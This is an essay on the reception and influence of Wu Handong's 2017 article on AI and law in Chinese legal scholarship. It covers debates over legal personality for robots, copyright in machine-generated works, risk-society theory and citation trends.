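# The influence and reception of Wu Handong's 2017 essay in Chinese AI law scholarship

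## Wu Handong's 2017 essay and what it argued

Wu Handong (吴汉东) is a Chinese scholar of intellectual property law. In 2017 he published "Institutional Arrangements and Legal Regulation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence" (人工智能时代的制度安排与法律规制) in 法律科学, the law journal of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, probably in its fifth issue of the year. Writers on the subject often name it among the most-cited early Chinese works on AI and law, though its exact rank is unconfirmed. Wu treated AI as a source of social risk, went through the areas of law it disturbs, and proposed a response combining prevention, ethics, technical controls and legislation. This outline and the positions attributed to the essay below have not been confirmed against its text.

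Wu was in his mid-sixties by then and near the top of his field. According to China Vitae, a collection of biographies of prominent Chinese figures, he was born in Hubei province in 1951, took his doctorate at Renmin University and became president of Zhongnan University of Economics and Law in 2000. He was a professor of civil law there, known for his work on the fair use of copyrighted material, and he advised the Supreme Court. *Intellectual Property Dreamcatcher*, an admiring 2014 profile on the website of China's intellectual property office, CNIPA, reports that he lectured the Politburo on intellectual property in May 2006, led the experts' draft of the national intellectual property strategy, and in 2010 led the experts' draft for the five-year plan on intellectual property. Someone with that career might well approach a new technology by asking what institutions the state should build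 for it.

### The setting in 2017

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol, and in May 2017 it beat China's Ke Jie. The matches drew public interest, some of it fearful. In March 2017 an opinion piece in *Beijing Youth Daily* (北京青年报, 2017) described public panic, said China's legal provision for AI was at an early stage, and called for a separate and complete body of AI law. Its author also wanted a clear standard for whether an AI could be a legal subject, and a division of rights and duties among developers, operators and users.

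In *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), dated 8 July, the State Council, China's cabinet, aimed to make the country the world's major centre of AI innovation by 2030. Most of the plan concerns research and industry, with the core AI industry meant to grow from 150 billion yuan in 2020 to 1 trillion in 2030. But officials also warned that AI could disrupt employment, damage law and social ethics, invade privacy and strain international relations. They wanted early preventive measures to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". The plan called for the first ethical norms, and regulations in some areas, by 2020; a first set of AI laws, and the ability to assess and control AI's safety, by 2025; and a fuller legal system by 2030.

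Elsewhere in the plan, the State Council asked for clarity about the "legal subject" of AI (人工智能法律主体) and the associated rights, duties and responsibilities. The Chinese phrase can mean either that an AI is itself a subject in law or the people whom the law holds answerable for an AI. Both supporters and opponents of robot personhood could therefore cite the plan.

Tencent Research Institute's *Ten Trends in Artificial Intelligence Law* (2021) also describes the plan as signals to the legal profession. The signals it identifies include support for "smart courts", which would use AI to collect evidence and analyse cases, and for degrees that combine AI with another subject, such as law.

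Chinese legal scholarship on AI was thin before this but grew quickly afterward. Liu Yanhong (2019), in *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判* ("A Critique of Anti-Intellectualism in AI Legal Research"), wrote that publications on AI in criminal law had grown explosively from 2017, and suggested that the plan might be the reason. This covers only one branch of law, and the cause is a guess, but the timing fits. The following summer, Sun Zhanli (2018), in *智能机器人法律人格问题论析* ("On the Legal Personality of Intelligent Robots"), called AI one of the hot topics of recent years and listed what scholars were debating: the legal personality of robots, liability for driverless cars, ownership of works made by AI, the replacement of lawyers, and the control of social risk. Most of those topics are also in Wu's essay, as outlined above. This doesn't show that he put them on the agenda, since others were writing at the same time,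 including the legal scholar Zheng Ge, whose article on AI and law came out in 2017.

### Risk society, and Wu's earlier use of it

The theory behind the essay comes from the German sociologist Ulrich Beck, who introduced the term "risk society" in a 1986 book. He argued that modern societies are increasingly occupied with dangers their own technology creates. A reactor accident, unlike a drought, comes from the same industry that supplies the electricity. Zhang Qingxiong (2021), in *反思现代风险社会中的危与机* ("Reflections on Danger and Opportunity in the Modern Risk Society"), attributes the underlying problem to a mismatch between how wealth grows and how risk grows, and adds that people often hide or misrepresent the risk.

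Chinese lawyers had taken up Beck well before AI became a topic. In *风险社会之刑法应对* ("The Response of Criminal Law to Risk Society"), Chen Xiaoming (2009) proposed a "risk criminal law" that would work alongside traditional criminal law and fill its gaps. He also warned that it would strain the basic principles of criminal law and carry great dangers of its own. Wu turned to Beck's theory in 2012.

Wu (2012), in *知识产权的制度风险与法律控制* ("Institutional Risks and Legal Control of Intellectual Property"), argued that intellectual property law is both an achievement of civilisation and a possible source of danger. Drawing on the literature on risk society, he took the view that modern risks arise from human decisions, cross borders, and take many forms. He divided the risks of intellectual property into two groups. Institutional risks come from the choice of legal rules, as when a developing country has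 to adopt strong patent protection before it has the experience or public support to run it. Technological risks come from the inventions that the law protects, such as genetic engineering and computer networks.

Wu argued that patents can harm public health in a field like medicine, because they give the holder exclusive use of an invention for a time. Patent law can't easily fix this, since exclusivity is the reward it offers. He therefore proposed a system alongside it in which the state would pay the patent holder a sum matching the invention's value to society, and the invention would then pass into the public domain. He thought intellectual property law would survive, but only if it changed and other institutions supplemented it.

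Two further ideas in the 2012 article matter for AI. First, Wu extended responsibility beyond the person who breaks a rule to the makers of a technology, the experts who assess it and the officials who set policy on it. He wanted to prevent what Beck called organised irresponsibility, where many people contribute to a danger and none has to account for it. Second, he wanted law to work with what he called technical regulation, a mixture of legal rules, policy and ethics that begins at the research stage, before any harm has occurred, and includes some public disclosure and a public say in decisions.

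This makes the reported outline of the 2017 essay unsurprising, though it is not evidence of what Wu wrote there. The sequence is the same, with AI in place of gene patents and file-sharing. If the outline is right, the technology and the range of law were new in 2017, but Wu had already used the theory.

### Can a robot be a person in law?

The essay surveys unsettled questions about legal personality, copyright, tort (the law of compensation for wrongs), personality rights such as privacy and reputation, traffic law and labour law. It starts with the question of legal personality, and the answer affects most of the others.

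A legal person can hold rights and duties in its own name. Human beings and companies are both legal persons. A company can own a building, sign a contract and be sued, and its shareholders don't normally owe its debts. A machine, by contrast, is property. Wu reportedly argued that a robot controlled by people, or by organizations that people form, does not qualify as an independent legal person. The condition about control leaves open how the law should treat a machine that nobody controls.

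That open case is what Chinese legal writers usually mean by strong AI. In their usage, weak AI performs set tasks as a tool, while strong AI would have a will or consciousness of its own. The distinction has little to do with capability, so a program that beats every human at Go is still weak AI if it has no will or consciousness. Shi Guanbin (2018), in *论智能机器人创作物的著作权保护* ("On Copyright Protection for Works Created by Intelligent Robots"), held that all legal discussion of AI presupposes weak AI, and that strong AI would be like the arrival of extraterrestrials, which existing law could not deal with. Sun saw a more gradual progression, in which early AI is a tool, but a robot that became aware of itself and able to express its intentions might one day receive a personality by legal fiction, perhaps after first holding a few particular rights such as copyright.

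The electronics company Xiaomi took a position close to the one attributed to Wu in a comment to the World Intellectual Property Organization, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. Xiaomi's *WIPO 意见反馈问题整理* ("Responses to WIPO's Questions") argues that robots controlled by people or companies are not independent subjects, and that intellectual property law can treat them only as human tools. The company thought it unwise to disturb the foundations of civil law in an age of weak AI, and was content to wait and see about much stronger AI.

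The control argument on its own does not rule out legal personhood for robots, because people also control companies, and companies are legal persons. To exclude robots, one must also explain why the law recognises companies. The usual answer is that a company is a group of people acting together. Its members and officers make its decisions, and its legal form serves their purposes. A robot does not combine people's wills in this way, and its owner can already own things, make contracts and pay damages without the robot becoming a legal person.

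A robot with duties but no property would also be unable to pay anyone it injured. Shi therefore proposed that, if legislators ever granted robots a fictional personality, they should require insurance for each robot and make its owner's earnings from its work available to its victims once the insurance ran out. The scheme would then depend on human money and a human owner, which supports the view that making the robot a legal person adds little.

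### Can a robot's output be a copyright work?

The second disputed position concerns text, images or music that an AI system produces. The questions are whether this output is a "work" under copyright law, which requires originality, and who owns the rights if it is.

Wu reportedly answered yes to the first question, provided the machine produced the content independently. On the second, he reportedly gave the rights to the people behind the machine, by analogy with the rules for works that employees create on the job. The robot would own nothing, which is consistent with his view of legal personality.

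The two answers are hard to reconcile. Chinese copyright law in 2017 recognised the person who created a work as its author, and allowed an organisation to count as the author when the work was made under its direction and expressed its will. Under both rules, a work comes from human beings. If a machine composes a melody independently, it isn't obvious whose creation the melody is, and the analogy with employees is awkward because an employee is a person who could have been the author. If a human being made the important choices, ownership is easy to settle, but then the machine didn't compose the melody independently.

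Shi judged originality by whether the output objectively differs from what already exists, regardless of how it was made. He then treated the robot's activity as indirect creation by its owner. On this approach, protection for the output doesn't depend on the robot's legal status, so a lawyer can reject robot personhood and still accept copyright in what robots make. Wu's two positions, as reported, require the same separation between copyright and personhood, but it is unconfirmed whether he argued for it or assumed it.

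### The other fields, and the proposed response

In the remaining fields, it is safer to credit Wu with raising problems than with solving them. In labour law, the question is what the state owes to workers whom machines replace. In personality rights, it is what protects people when AI systems collect and process their private information. The essay's outline includes both fields, which shows that he thought existing rules were under strain there, but not that he had rules to replace them.

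A crash involving a self-driving car brings tort and traffic law together, and it is a useful case for following the argument from risk to institution. Suppose that a car driving itself misreads a junction and hits another car, injuring the driver. The passenger was reading and had no reason to intervene. (The case is an illustration. Its details are not Wu's.)

In Beck's terms this is a manufactured danger, because the system meant to make driving safer has caused the accident. When two motor vehicles collided, Chinese traffic law in 2017 applied compulsory insurance first and then divided the remaining loss according to fault. This leaves a gap, because fault assumed a driver whose conduct a court could judge, and here there is no such driver. The injured woman could sue the manufacturer under product liability, but she would have to show that the software was defective and that the accident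 was not just bad luck. Even then the manufacturer could escape liability by proving that science could not have detected the defect when the car went on sale. That defence might succeed fairly often for a system that learns from data and whose makers can't always explain its decisions.

Someone has been injured, several parties contributed, and possibly none of them has to pay. Giving the car legal personality would not help her, since the car has no money. The remaining option is to supplement the existing rules. The essay reportedly concludes that safety should be the leading value, and that ethical norms should come first, followed by technical and legal controls on risk. For the self-driving car, that could mean testing before it may use public roads, a duty on the manufacturer to record what the system did, and an insurance fund that pays the victim before fault is settled. The wider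 responsibility Wu had proposed in 2012 would also cover the experts who certified the car and the officials who allowed it on the road.

The essay sets out a programme for institutions but leaves the hardest choices to whoever drafts the rules. Making safety the leading value does not settle how much testing is enough or how much delay is worth accepting for it. The State Council's plan followed a similar order, with ethical norms and some regulations by 2020 and a first set of AI laws by 2025. If the essay appeared in the journal's fifth issue, it came out in the autumn, when the plan was already public, so the resemblance can't be evidence that Wu influenced the plan.

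## How widely the essay was cited, and why

There is no confirmed count of the works that cite Wu's essay, so its rank among early Chinese works on AI and law is also unconfirmed. A citation count is usable only if its database and date are given. CNKI, China's main database of academic articles, includes citations from theses, while CSSCI, the Chinese index of leading social science journals, covers fewer publications, so the same article can have very different totals in each. Totals also grow over time, which favours older work. Ranking the essay would require comparing the counts for AI law articles from 2017, 2018 and 2019 in one database on one day, and allowing for the extra year or two that the earliest had been available.

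Surveys that count articles are easier to find. For *人文社科领域人工智能研究论文及基金项目分析* ("AI Papers and Funded Projects in the Humanities and Social Sciences"), Wuhan University Library (2021) searched CNKI on 28 September 2021 and found 6,188 articles on AI published in CSSCI journals since 2017. The librarians also listed influential papers, chosen by journal quality and citations, but the list covers only papers from 2020 onward, so it excludes Wu's essay. Only two of the 35 Chinese papers on the list are about law, one on discrimination by AI systems and the other on AI in criminal justice.

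*基于文献计量分析的法学核心刊物发文现状及研究热点分析* ("Publications and Research Topics in Core Law Journals"), a study of 13,700 articles from 2016 to 2021, puts AI among the main topics of legal research, along with the Civil Code and judicial reform. We can't infer from the subject's popularity which articles people cited.

### How fast the field grew

The most useful figures on growth come from *法學學術期刊如何回應數字法學* ("How Law Journals Respond to Digital Law") by Sun Jianwei (2026), a deputy editor of the law journal 东方法学. On 8 March 2025, he searched CNKI for law articles on digital subjects in CSSCI journals and compared them with all law articles in those journals.

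| Year | Digital-law articles | All law articles | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 787 | 8,875 | 8.9% |
| 2017 | 912 | 8,926 | 10.2% |
| 2018 | 1,063 | 7,920 | 13.4% |
| 2019 | 1,356 | 8,378 | 16.2% |
| 2020 | 1,429 | 8,453 | 16.9% |
| 2021 | 1,605 | 8,468 | 19.0% |
| 2022 | 1,924 | 8,526 | 22.6% |
| 2023 | 1,975 | 8,511 | 23.2% |
| 2024 | 1,935 | 8,285 | 23.4% |

These counts cover more than articles on AI. Six of Sun's 13 search terms are closely related to AI: artificial intelligence, robots, algorithms, large models, deepfakes and automated driving. The other seven are digital law, networks, big data, platform liability, blockchain, the metaverse and personal information. An article on online defamation could be counted without mentioning AI, which helps explain why there were already 787 articles in 2016.

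Still, the growth is large, and it isn't an effect of the shrinking total. The number of law articles fell by about 7% between 2016 and 2024, while the number on digital subjects more than doubled. From 2018 to 2024, CSSCI journals published 11,287 digital-law articles, any of which could have cited an essay from 2017. An essay published in 2022 missed more than half of that period.

The rise looks more or less steep depending on the search. In an earlier survey, *网络法领域论著分析* ("Works on Network Law"), Wuhan University Library (2021) used a narrower definition and found 3,786 Chinese articles in total by December 2020. Its yearly count rose from 309 in 2016 to 375 in 2017, fell to 214 in 2018 and rose again to 404 in 2019, while Sun's figures show no drop in 2018.

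### What Wang Liming cited the essay for

Writers may cite a work to build on it, dispute it, or support a passing remark. *人工智能时代对民法学的新挑战* ("New Challenges to Civil Law Scholarship in the Age of AI"; Wang Liming, 2018) cites Wu's essay once, and the citation is closer to a passing reference.

Wang, a law professor at Renmin University, wrote while China was drafting its Civil Code, and he wanted the drafters to take AI into account. He covers the legal status of robots, personality rights, property in data, intellectual property and liability for injuries, including those caused by driverless cars. Most of these topics are also in Wu's essay, so a reader who compared the two might well conclude that Wang had followed Wu.

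The footnotes don't bear this out. Wang cites Wu in his discussion of personal information, just after describing a criminal case in which the offenders used AI to defeat verification codes within milliseconds and obtain people's data. He observes that the General Provisions of the Civil Law, passed in 2017, protected personal information but had no specific rule on the use of AI to collect or exploit it. Future legislation, he writes, should prevent the illegal collection, leaking and sale of data in AI applications. There he refers the reader to Wu's essay, without quoting it or giving a page. (His note puts the essay in the fifth issue of 2017, which supports the date given earlier.)

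On the legal status of robots, Wang reaches a conclusion close to the one attributed to Wu. He would not make robots civil subjects for now, because people create them as objects, algorithms determine what they do, and they can't hold rights or bear duties independently. But he cites other writers instead of Wu, referring to Yuan Zeng for the view that AI should have legal personality and to Li Sheng in support of his own view that existing law can cope.

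Wang assigns the copyright in a robot's work to the robot's owner and cites nobody on this point, although copyright is Wu's own subject. He also doesn't mention Wu when he proposes a new form of compulsory insurance for driverless cars.

So Wang knew the essay and thought it relevant to the law on data. Nothing in his article shows that he took its framework or order of topics from Wu. Similar lists of topics were common by then. Sun Zhanli gave one in the same year, and Wang quotes the State Council's warning about employment, ethics and privacy. A citation count would still treat Wang's article the same as a long reply to Wu.

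### Xiaomi's comment to WIPO

Xiaomi's comment may contain Wu's ideas without naming him. Its passage on robots' legal status, in the company's answers on patents, is very close to the position attributed to Wu, including the condition about control.

The resemblance isn't enough to show borrowing. The wording of Wu's essay on this point is unconfirmed, and Xiaomi names no author for the passage. Even if the words are Wu's, they might come from something else he wrote, such as his 2019 article on AI-generated inventions and patent law, which would be a more natural source for a document on patents.

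To support their view, Xiaomi's staff also cited a European Parliament resolution of February 2017 for the principle that the law ultimately governs people, however AI develops. They added their own argument that if a program had legal personality, the people who trained it could impose whatever they liked on it and leave the program to bear the liability. The document ends by asking colleagues to add to the plan of work, so it looks like a working draft, which may be why it has so few references.

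### Why writers might have cited it

The simplest explanation is that Wu's essay was published early. It came out just before the number of articles that could cite it rose, and once a few authors had cited it, others could find it in their footnotes. But other early articles had the same advantage. Wang's footnotes include Yuan's article on limited legal personality for AI, which, like Wu's essay, appeared in the fifth issue of a 2017 journal, and Zheng Ge's article on AI and law from October of that year. Timing therefore can't explain why one of the three was cited more than the others, if one was.

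Wu's reputation probably also helped, since an author looking for a respectable reference on AI and law would have recognised his name. This is hard to test without comparing him with less prominent authors who wrote on the same subject in the same year. If readers had mainly come to him as an authority on intellectual property, they would probably have cited him on copyright, and Wang did not. But that is only one article, and a famous scholar can attract citations on any subject.

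An explanation based on the essay's breadth fits Wang's footnote better. Specialists in privacy, copyright, accidents or employment have a reason to mention a survey that touches on their field, even if the rest doesn't interest them. Their citations would tend to be brief, because a survey offers less on any one point than a specialised article. Sun Jianwei observes that some law journals prefer broad treatments to narrow ones partly because of citation numbers, so at least some editors expect broad articles to be cited more. Testing this explanation properly would require a good sample of citing articles, sorted by field and by what each one cites the essay for.

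Finally, the essay's form may help explain its citations. Chinese scholars use the term policy-proposal research (对策论) for work that identifies a social problem and recommends measures to the state, and the reported outline of Wu's essay fits that description. Such work may be cited more widely because its readers include officials and legislators as well as academics.

Zhou Xiang and Liu Dongliang (2020) provide some evidence on this in *法学研究目标受众选择的大数据分析* ("A Big-Data Analysis of the Choice of Target Audience in Legal Research"). They used abstracts to classify about 25,000 articles by intended audience. The articles were published between 2000 and 2018 in 15 core law journals, including the one that published Wu's essay. The four audiences were legislators, the judges and officials who apply the law, the country's governing authorities, and other scholars.

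Three people first sorted 1,954 abstracts by hand, and reached more than 90% agreement after meeting to settle their differences. Zhou and Liu then trained three statistical models on these examples and used them to sort the rest, with just over 80% accuracy. Some articles fit more than one category, so they needed a rule for placing them. For instance, an article that interpreted a statute and then proposed amending it was put in the category for judges and officials.

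Articles addressed to other scholars averaged 1,095 downloads, compared with 1,237 for those addressed to legislators, 1,301 for those addressed to the governing authorities, and 1,378 for those addressed to judges and officials. Articles recommending legislation, the form closest to Wu's essay, had about 13% more downloads than articles for scholars, while those helping judges decide cases had about 26% more.

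The advantage of writing for legislators explains very little about any single article's downloads. The correlation between intended audience and downloads was 0.03, which is unlikely to be chance with this many articles but accounts for only about a tenth of one percent of the variation in downloads. The journal mattered far more. Articles in the two most prestigious journals, 法学研究 and 中国法学, averaged 2.39 times as many downloads as those elsewhere, but Wu's essay appeared in neither. Writing for legislators was also common. The models put between 28% and 31% of the articles in that category, so thousands of articles shared whatever benefit it brought.

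Another problem is that Zhou and Liu measured downloads, not citations. They chose downloads because citations come mostly from other academics, and they wanted to include readers in government and the courts, who may find an article useful without citing it. They drew no conclusion about cause and effect, because authors may choose a subject that is already attracting readers.

Their figures on article age suggest that the policy form may help for only a few years. Downloads of articles for legislators levelled off about four years after publication, while those for judges and officials kept growing for longer. These figures compare articles of different ages in November 2018 rather than following the same articles over time. They also found that articles proposing legislation tend to multiply before a law passes, and that articles interpreting the law predominate afterwards. Wang had cited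 Wu on the need for rules about personal data, and that need became less pressing when China's Personal Information Protection Law took effect in November 2021.

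## Disputes over robots, copyright and risk since 2017

### The status of robots

Scholars who cite Wu on the legal status of robots disagree about what he thought. Sun Zhanli quotes the central sentence, in which Wu writes that a robot controlled by natural persons or groups of them is not yet fit to be an independent subject. So Wu did hold the position usually attributed to him. Sun calls it the "control" view and takes it to imply that a robot outside human control might qualify.

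That doesn't follow, just as a rule that children can't vote doesn't give the vote to every adult. The words "not yet" slightly support Sun's reading, but Shi Guanbin (2019), in *人工智能民事主体资格论* ("On the Civil-Law Status of AI"), reports more of Wu's reasoning. On Shi's account, Wu compared robots with companies. A company is a group of natural persons with a will of its own, whereas a robot lacks the human mind and spirit, so Wu doubted that the law should invent a personality for it. This reasoning would also exclude an uncontrolled robot, unless it had acquired a mind like ours. Shi therefore counts Wu among the opponents of robot personality, which seems the better reading.

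Scholars at the other end of the debate proposed treating AI as an "electronic person" (电子人), a new kind of legal subject. Shi traces the idea to a 2018 article by Guo Shaofei. Supporters cite three precedents. Japan entered Paro, a robot pet for the elderly, in a household register, with its inventor as its father. An American regulator told Google that it could treat a self-driving system as the "driver" of a car. The legal affairs committee of the European Parliament proposed electronic personhood for the most sophisticated robots. These precedents are weak, because the Japanese registration looks ceremonial, the American decision concerns the meaning of "driver" in vehicle rules, and the European plan was only a proposal.

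There is also a practical argument. Suppose a care robot orders supplies that its patient considers too expensive. If the robot is property, the patient bears the whole cost of its decision. If it is a legal person, the law could treat it as the patient's agent and apply the rules for agents who exceed their instructions. But those rules help only if someone can compensate the seller, and the robot has no money. Guo's conclusion contradicts Wu's, though whether Guo cites him is unconfirmed.

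Sun Zhanli takes a gradual approach, between Guo's position and Wu's, in which the status of robots changes as they develop. The law might let machines hold copyright once they acted with some autonomy, as Microsoft's chatbot Xiaoice did when it wrote a book of poems in 2017. In practice, this would leave the poems in the public domain. Moving by stages sensibly avoids deciding too early, but it needs a test for passing from one stage to the next. Sun proposes self-awareness, which is very hard to establish in a machine.

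Feng Jie (2019), in *人工智能体法律主体地位的法理反思* ("Jurisprudential Reflections on the Legal Status of AI Agents"), rejected any such halfway status, arguing that something either is a legal subject or isn't, even if some subjects have fewer rights than others. To qualify, Feng argued, a candidate must actually be able to understand rights and duties and act on them, and there must be a good reason for the law to grant it the status.

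Companies pass the test because human beings do the understanding for them. When a director signs a contract within the powers given by the company's charter, the law attributes the signature to the company. This arrangement is justified because it separates the company's assets from those of its investors and limits what the investors can lose.

Animals fail, in Feng's view, even the cleverest. A chimpanzee can learn that stealing a banana leads to a beating, and will stop stealing. It doesn't learn that stealing is wrong. Feng thought a robot was in the same position, since it could register that an action had bad results and avoid it next time without ever grasping that it ought not to have done it. Nor do human officers act for it, as they do for a company. (Feng calls these machines "strong AI", but means systems that derive their own rules from examples. Most of the other writers would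 call them weak.)

Feng cites Wu's essay as an example of the view that robots aren't legal subjects, and argues for that view at much greater length. Feng's argument that robots don't understand duties is open to an objection that Shi makes against Wu. Infants don't understand duties either, yet every legal system treats them as persons. Feng could answer that infants belong to the species for whose benefit the law exists, but the argument would then rest on species rather than the capacity to understand.

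The argument about liability is more convincing, because it doesn't depend on what goes on inside the machine. Feng considers compensating a robot's victim with money from its owner, maker or user, from a compensation fund, or from compulsory insurance. People supply the money in all three cases, and none requires the robot to be a legal person. Making it one could even do harm, because its owner could set aside a small sum as the robot's property and refuse to pay any more, just as a dog's owner could if the dog were liable for its own bites.

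Shi didn't think any of this made robot personality impossible. He pointed out that companies are also tools people use to make money, and thought the law could give robots a limited personality if that proved useful. But he saw no urgent need for it, because existing law could deal with machine-made works and driverless cars. His disagreement with Wu is mostly about theory, since neither wanted the law to recognise robots as persons yet.

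### Who owns what a machine makes?

The fifth issue of 法律科学 for 2017, which carried Wu's survey, also gave readers three specialised articles on AI and copyright that they could use instead. Wang Qian wrote on the status of AI-generated content in copyright law, Yi Jiming on whether AI creations are works, and Liang Zhiwen on how to protect them. A fourth article on AI, by Si Xiao and Cao Jianfeng, covered civil liability. The footnotes of Sun Zhanli and of Shi's 2018 article place all four in that issue.

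Shi did that in 2018. He cited Wang, Yi and Liang but not Wu, although he reached a similar conclusion, that the output should be protected and the rights should go to a human. He first cited Wu's essay the following year, when writing about personality.

Wu had reportedly accepted that content a machine produced independently could be a work. Wang Qian was the best-known opponent of protecting such content. Li Weimin defended protection in a 2018 article whose subtitle names Wang as the person he was arguing against, and Wang returned to the question in 2023. Wan Yong and Li Yalan (2026), in *论人工智能时代著作权法的功能实现* ("Realising the Function of Copyright Law in the Age of AI"), report one of Wang's later arguments, that American law had for years refused to protect images made from prompts alone and the American AI industry did not seem to have suffered.

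This directly answers Shi's argument that without copyright anyone could use machine-made works freely, and developers would therefore invest less. Wang's evidence is suggestive, but the United States had other advantages in AI, and its industry might have done well under almost any copyright rule.

Shi also set out the opponents' argument about originality, which he took from an American article by Robert Yu. They argue that a machine given the same material always produces the same result, while two painters copying the same photograph would never produce identical pictures. They conclude that the machine calculates rather than creates, and has no room for individual expression.

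Shi replied that calculation can embody the ingenuity of the people who designed it. He based his idea that the owner creates indirectly, through the robot, on criminal law, which can hold someone responsible for a crime committed through another person. But his test of originality requires only that the output differ from what already exists, which makes protection very easy to get. Someone who left an image generator running overnight could own thousands of pictures that nobody had designed or looked at.

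Wu seems to have moved toward a more human-centred account. In 2018 he published an article with Zhang Ping and Zhang Xiaojin on AI's challenge to intellectual property law. Shi cites it for the view that AI output is a machine-created work but essentially the joint product of a human being and a machine. If that is a fair summary, the joint-product view eases the difficulty in Wu's 2017 position, which reportedly required the machine to produce the work independently but then gave the rights to people. Wu wrote about AI-generated inventions in 2019 and AI-generated works in 2020, but it is unconfirmed whether he kept the idea of a joint product.

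The idea also does not specify which human counts. An image generator has a company that trained it and a user who types the prompts, and the two may never have been in contact, whereas in 2017 it was natural to imagine a robot with an owner.

In 2023, the Beijing Internet Court ruled on a case in which a user surnamed Li sued someone surnamed Liu over a picture Li had made with an image generator. The court ruled that copyright protected the picture and treated Li as its author. Wan and Li Yalan report that the judges relied on the plaintiff having adjusted the model's settings as needed and made the final selection. Wu would presumably have welcomed copyright in the picture and a human owner, but the court's reason was that a person had made the creative choices, which is almost the opposite of independent production by a machine.

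Wan and Li Yalan think the court was wrong. They divide the process into three steps: the user chooses a prompt, the model generates a picture, and the user decides whether to keep it. Only the second step determines what the picture looks like, they argue, and the third comes too late to count as creation, just as deciding to publish a book doesn't make a publisher its author.

They also do not accept that the model is simply a tool like a pen, which adds no choices of its own, because the model fills in everything that the prompt leaves open. They find cameras easier to defend because a photographer who points a camera at a mountain gets a picture of that mountain, from the chosen angle and distance.

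The three steps are less clear when the user repeats them many times. The American creator of *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture made with AI, entered at least 624 prompts. He learned something from each rejection about what to ask for next, so selection was part of the process as well as its end. Wan and Li Yalan answer that a longer prompt is still only a more detailed request, and that each new round modifies a picture the machine made. They accept that changes the user makes by hand afterward may count as creative. On this view, courts would look for creativity in those changes and give no credit for days of careful prompting.

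Their argument also reverses the one Shi reported in 2018, though it reaches the same conclusion. Opponents then said that machine output couldn't be original because it never varied, which isn't true of image generators that give different pictures for the same prompt. Opponents now object that the output varies too much for the user to control.

Wan and Li Yalan discuss originality at length without citing Wu, and argue mainly with more recent writers. By 2026 the dispute was about prompts, which the reported outline of Wu's essay doesn't mention. Ding (2024), in *Deconstruction and Reconstruction of Copyright*, changed the question again by linking the output to the training data. He argues that if AI companies may train on other people's works under fair use, their models' output should belong to the public domain, perhaps with some weaker protection, and that otherwise the companies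 should receive economic rights in it. This bargain is somewhat fair, but it hardly addresses the user in whose favour the Beijing court ruled.

### Were these real questions?

Liu Yanhong, a law professor at Southeast University, thought much of this research was a waste of effort. In her 2019 critique, she doesn't name Wu or cite him in the footnotes. She makes three charges against the field, which apply to his essay to very different degrees.

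She first accuses legal scholars of calling ordinary automation AI. One of her examples is the death of a worker at a Volkswagen factory in Germany in 2015, which many writers described as a killing by a robot, although the machine had only carried out an automatic routine. She remarks that, by that standard, lawyers could have begun studying AI when tractors first injured farmers. She also found an article in a leading law journal that discussed thefts from cash machines as a problem of the AI age, although China's first cash machine dates from 1987.

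Some of the articles already mentioned contain this mistake. Feng had used the Volkswagen death to illustrate the dangers of AI one issue earlier in the same journal, 东方法学. Sun Zhanli cited a 1978 incident involving a Japanese cutting machine and repeated a story about a chess computer that electrocuted a Soviet champion in 1989 after losing to him. Wu's essay shows little sign of the same mistake, because the driverless cars and machine-written texts it discusses are AI by any ordinary definition.

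Liu's second charge is that scholars invent false problems. In 2017 Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to Sophia, a talking robot, which led several of them to ask whether dismantling her would be murder. Liu dismissed the citizenship as a publicity stunt. She and Wu largely agree on robot personality. She even makes the comparison with companies that Shi attributes to him, observing that a company's will comes from the people who run it, so its status is no argument for granting personality to robots.

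Liu Yanhong would have disagreed with him on copyright. She considered protection for AI-generated content a false problem because a machine has no feelings to express and so can't create a work. A computer's poem, she wrote, lacks even the outer form of poetry. But the question is real even if the answer is no. The Beijing court had to rule on it in Li v. Liu, and Wan and Li Yalan needed a long argument to reach the same conclusion as Liu Yanhong about prompt-only output.

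The third charge is the most relevant to Wu. Liu distinguished research that solves particular problems from legal doctrine (法教义学), which interprets existing law and keeps its parts consistent. She thought legal research on AI had produced plenty of the first kind of work and almost no doctrine. In her view, scholars saw a new problem and proposed a new law without asking how it would affect the rest of the legal system.

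Her main example is again legal personality for robots. She asks whether a robot that owned the copyright in its work could sue the company that took the work, and whether an engineer would need the robot's consent to change its program. She finds criminal punishment even more absurd, because deleting a robot's data is what a repair shop does and causes the robot no pain.

Wu's recommendations, as Sun Zhanli summarises them, resemble what Liu was complaining about. Wu wanted the state to issue a national development strategy as soon as possible, draw up an ethical charter for robots, and pass special legislation on robots when the time was right. These are proposals to the government, not interpretations of existing rules. Yet Wu was also cautious about changing the existing system. He did not accept robots as legal persons, and on ownership he reportedly relied on an analogy with the rules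 for works made by employees. Liu's criticism therefore fits Wu's proposals for regulation better than his treatment of private law.

It may also be wrong to treat a policy proposal as failed doctrine, because doctrine needs rules to interpret, and in 2017 China had very few specifically about AI. Liu argued that general rules were enough. In her view, AI had not challenged the foundations of law, and the only difficulty was applying familiar principles in new settings, such as deciding how much care a person must take when using a new technology. That may have been too optimistic for driverless cars and personal data.

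In making this point, Liu quotes Chen Jinghui's 2018 article in 比较法研究, which is about where the legal challenge of AI should begin. She borrows his phrase "a challenge to law" and says that many of the supposed problems do not amount to one. Chen's title suggests a narrower complaint than Liu's, that scholars had started in the wrong place. It is unconfirmed whether he had Wu in mind.

Sun Zhanli had published one reply in 2018, before Liu wrote. Sun conceded that the conditions for giving robots legal personality did not yet exist, but held that studying the question could still help to solve present problems. A legislature will probably legislate badly if nobody has thought about a problem before it becomes a crisis. This argument supports research on problems that are fairly close, but it is less persuasive for machines with minds of their own, because nobody knows what they would be like.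 Liu added that if such machines were cleverer than people, they would hardly accept rules that today's lawyers had written for them.

Shi, who lists Liu's critique in his references but does not name her in the text, took a similar view on that point. He thought it would be foolish to write laws for an independent superintelligence, but insisted that copyright in machine-made works, liability for driverless cars and the protection of privacy were real questions, and that the first two put serious pressure on existing doctrine.

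Sun Jianwei returned to the dispute in 2026. He quotes Liu's remark that law is neither metaphysics nor science fiction and calls it thought-provoking. But he thinks journals should leave room for moderately speculative work, since technology can change quickly and debate helps to separate real questions from false ones. He has a stake in the matter as deputy editor of 东方法学, which published both Liu's critique and the article on copyright by Feng, Sun Zhanli and Shi.

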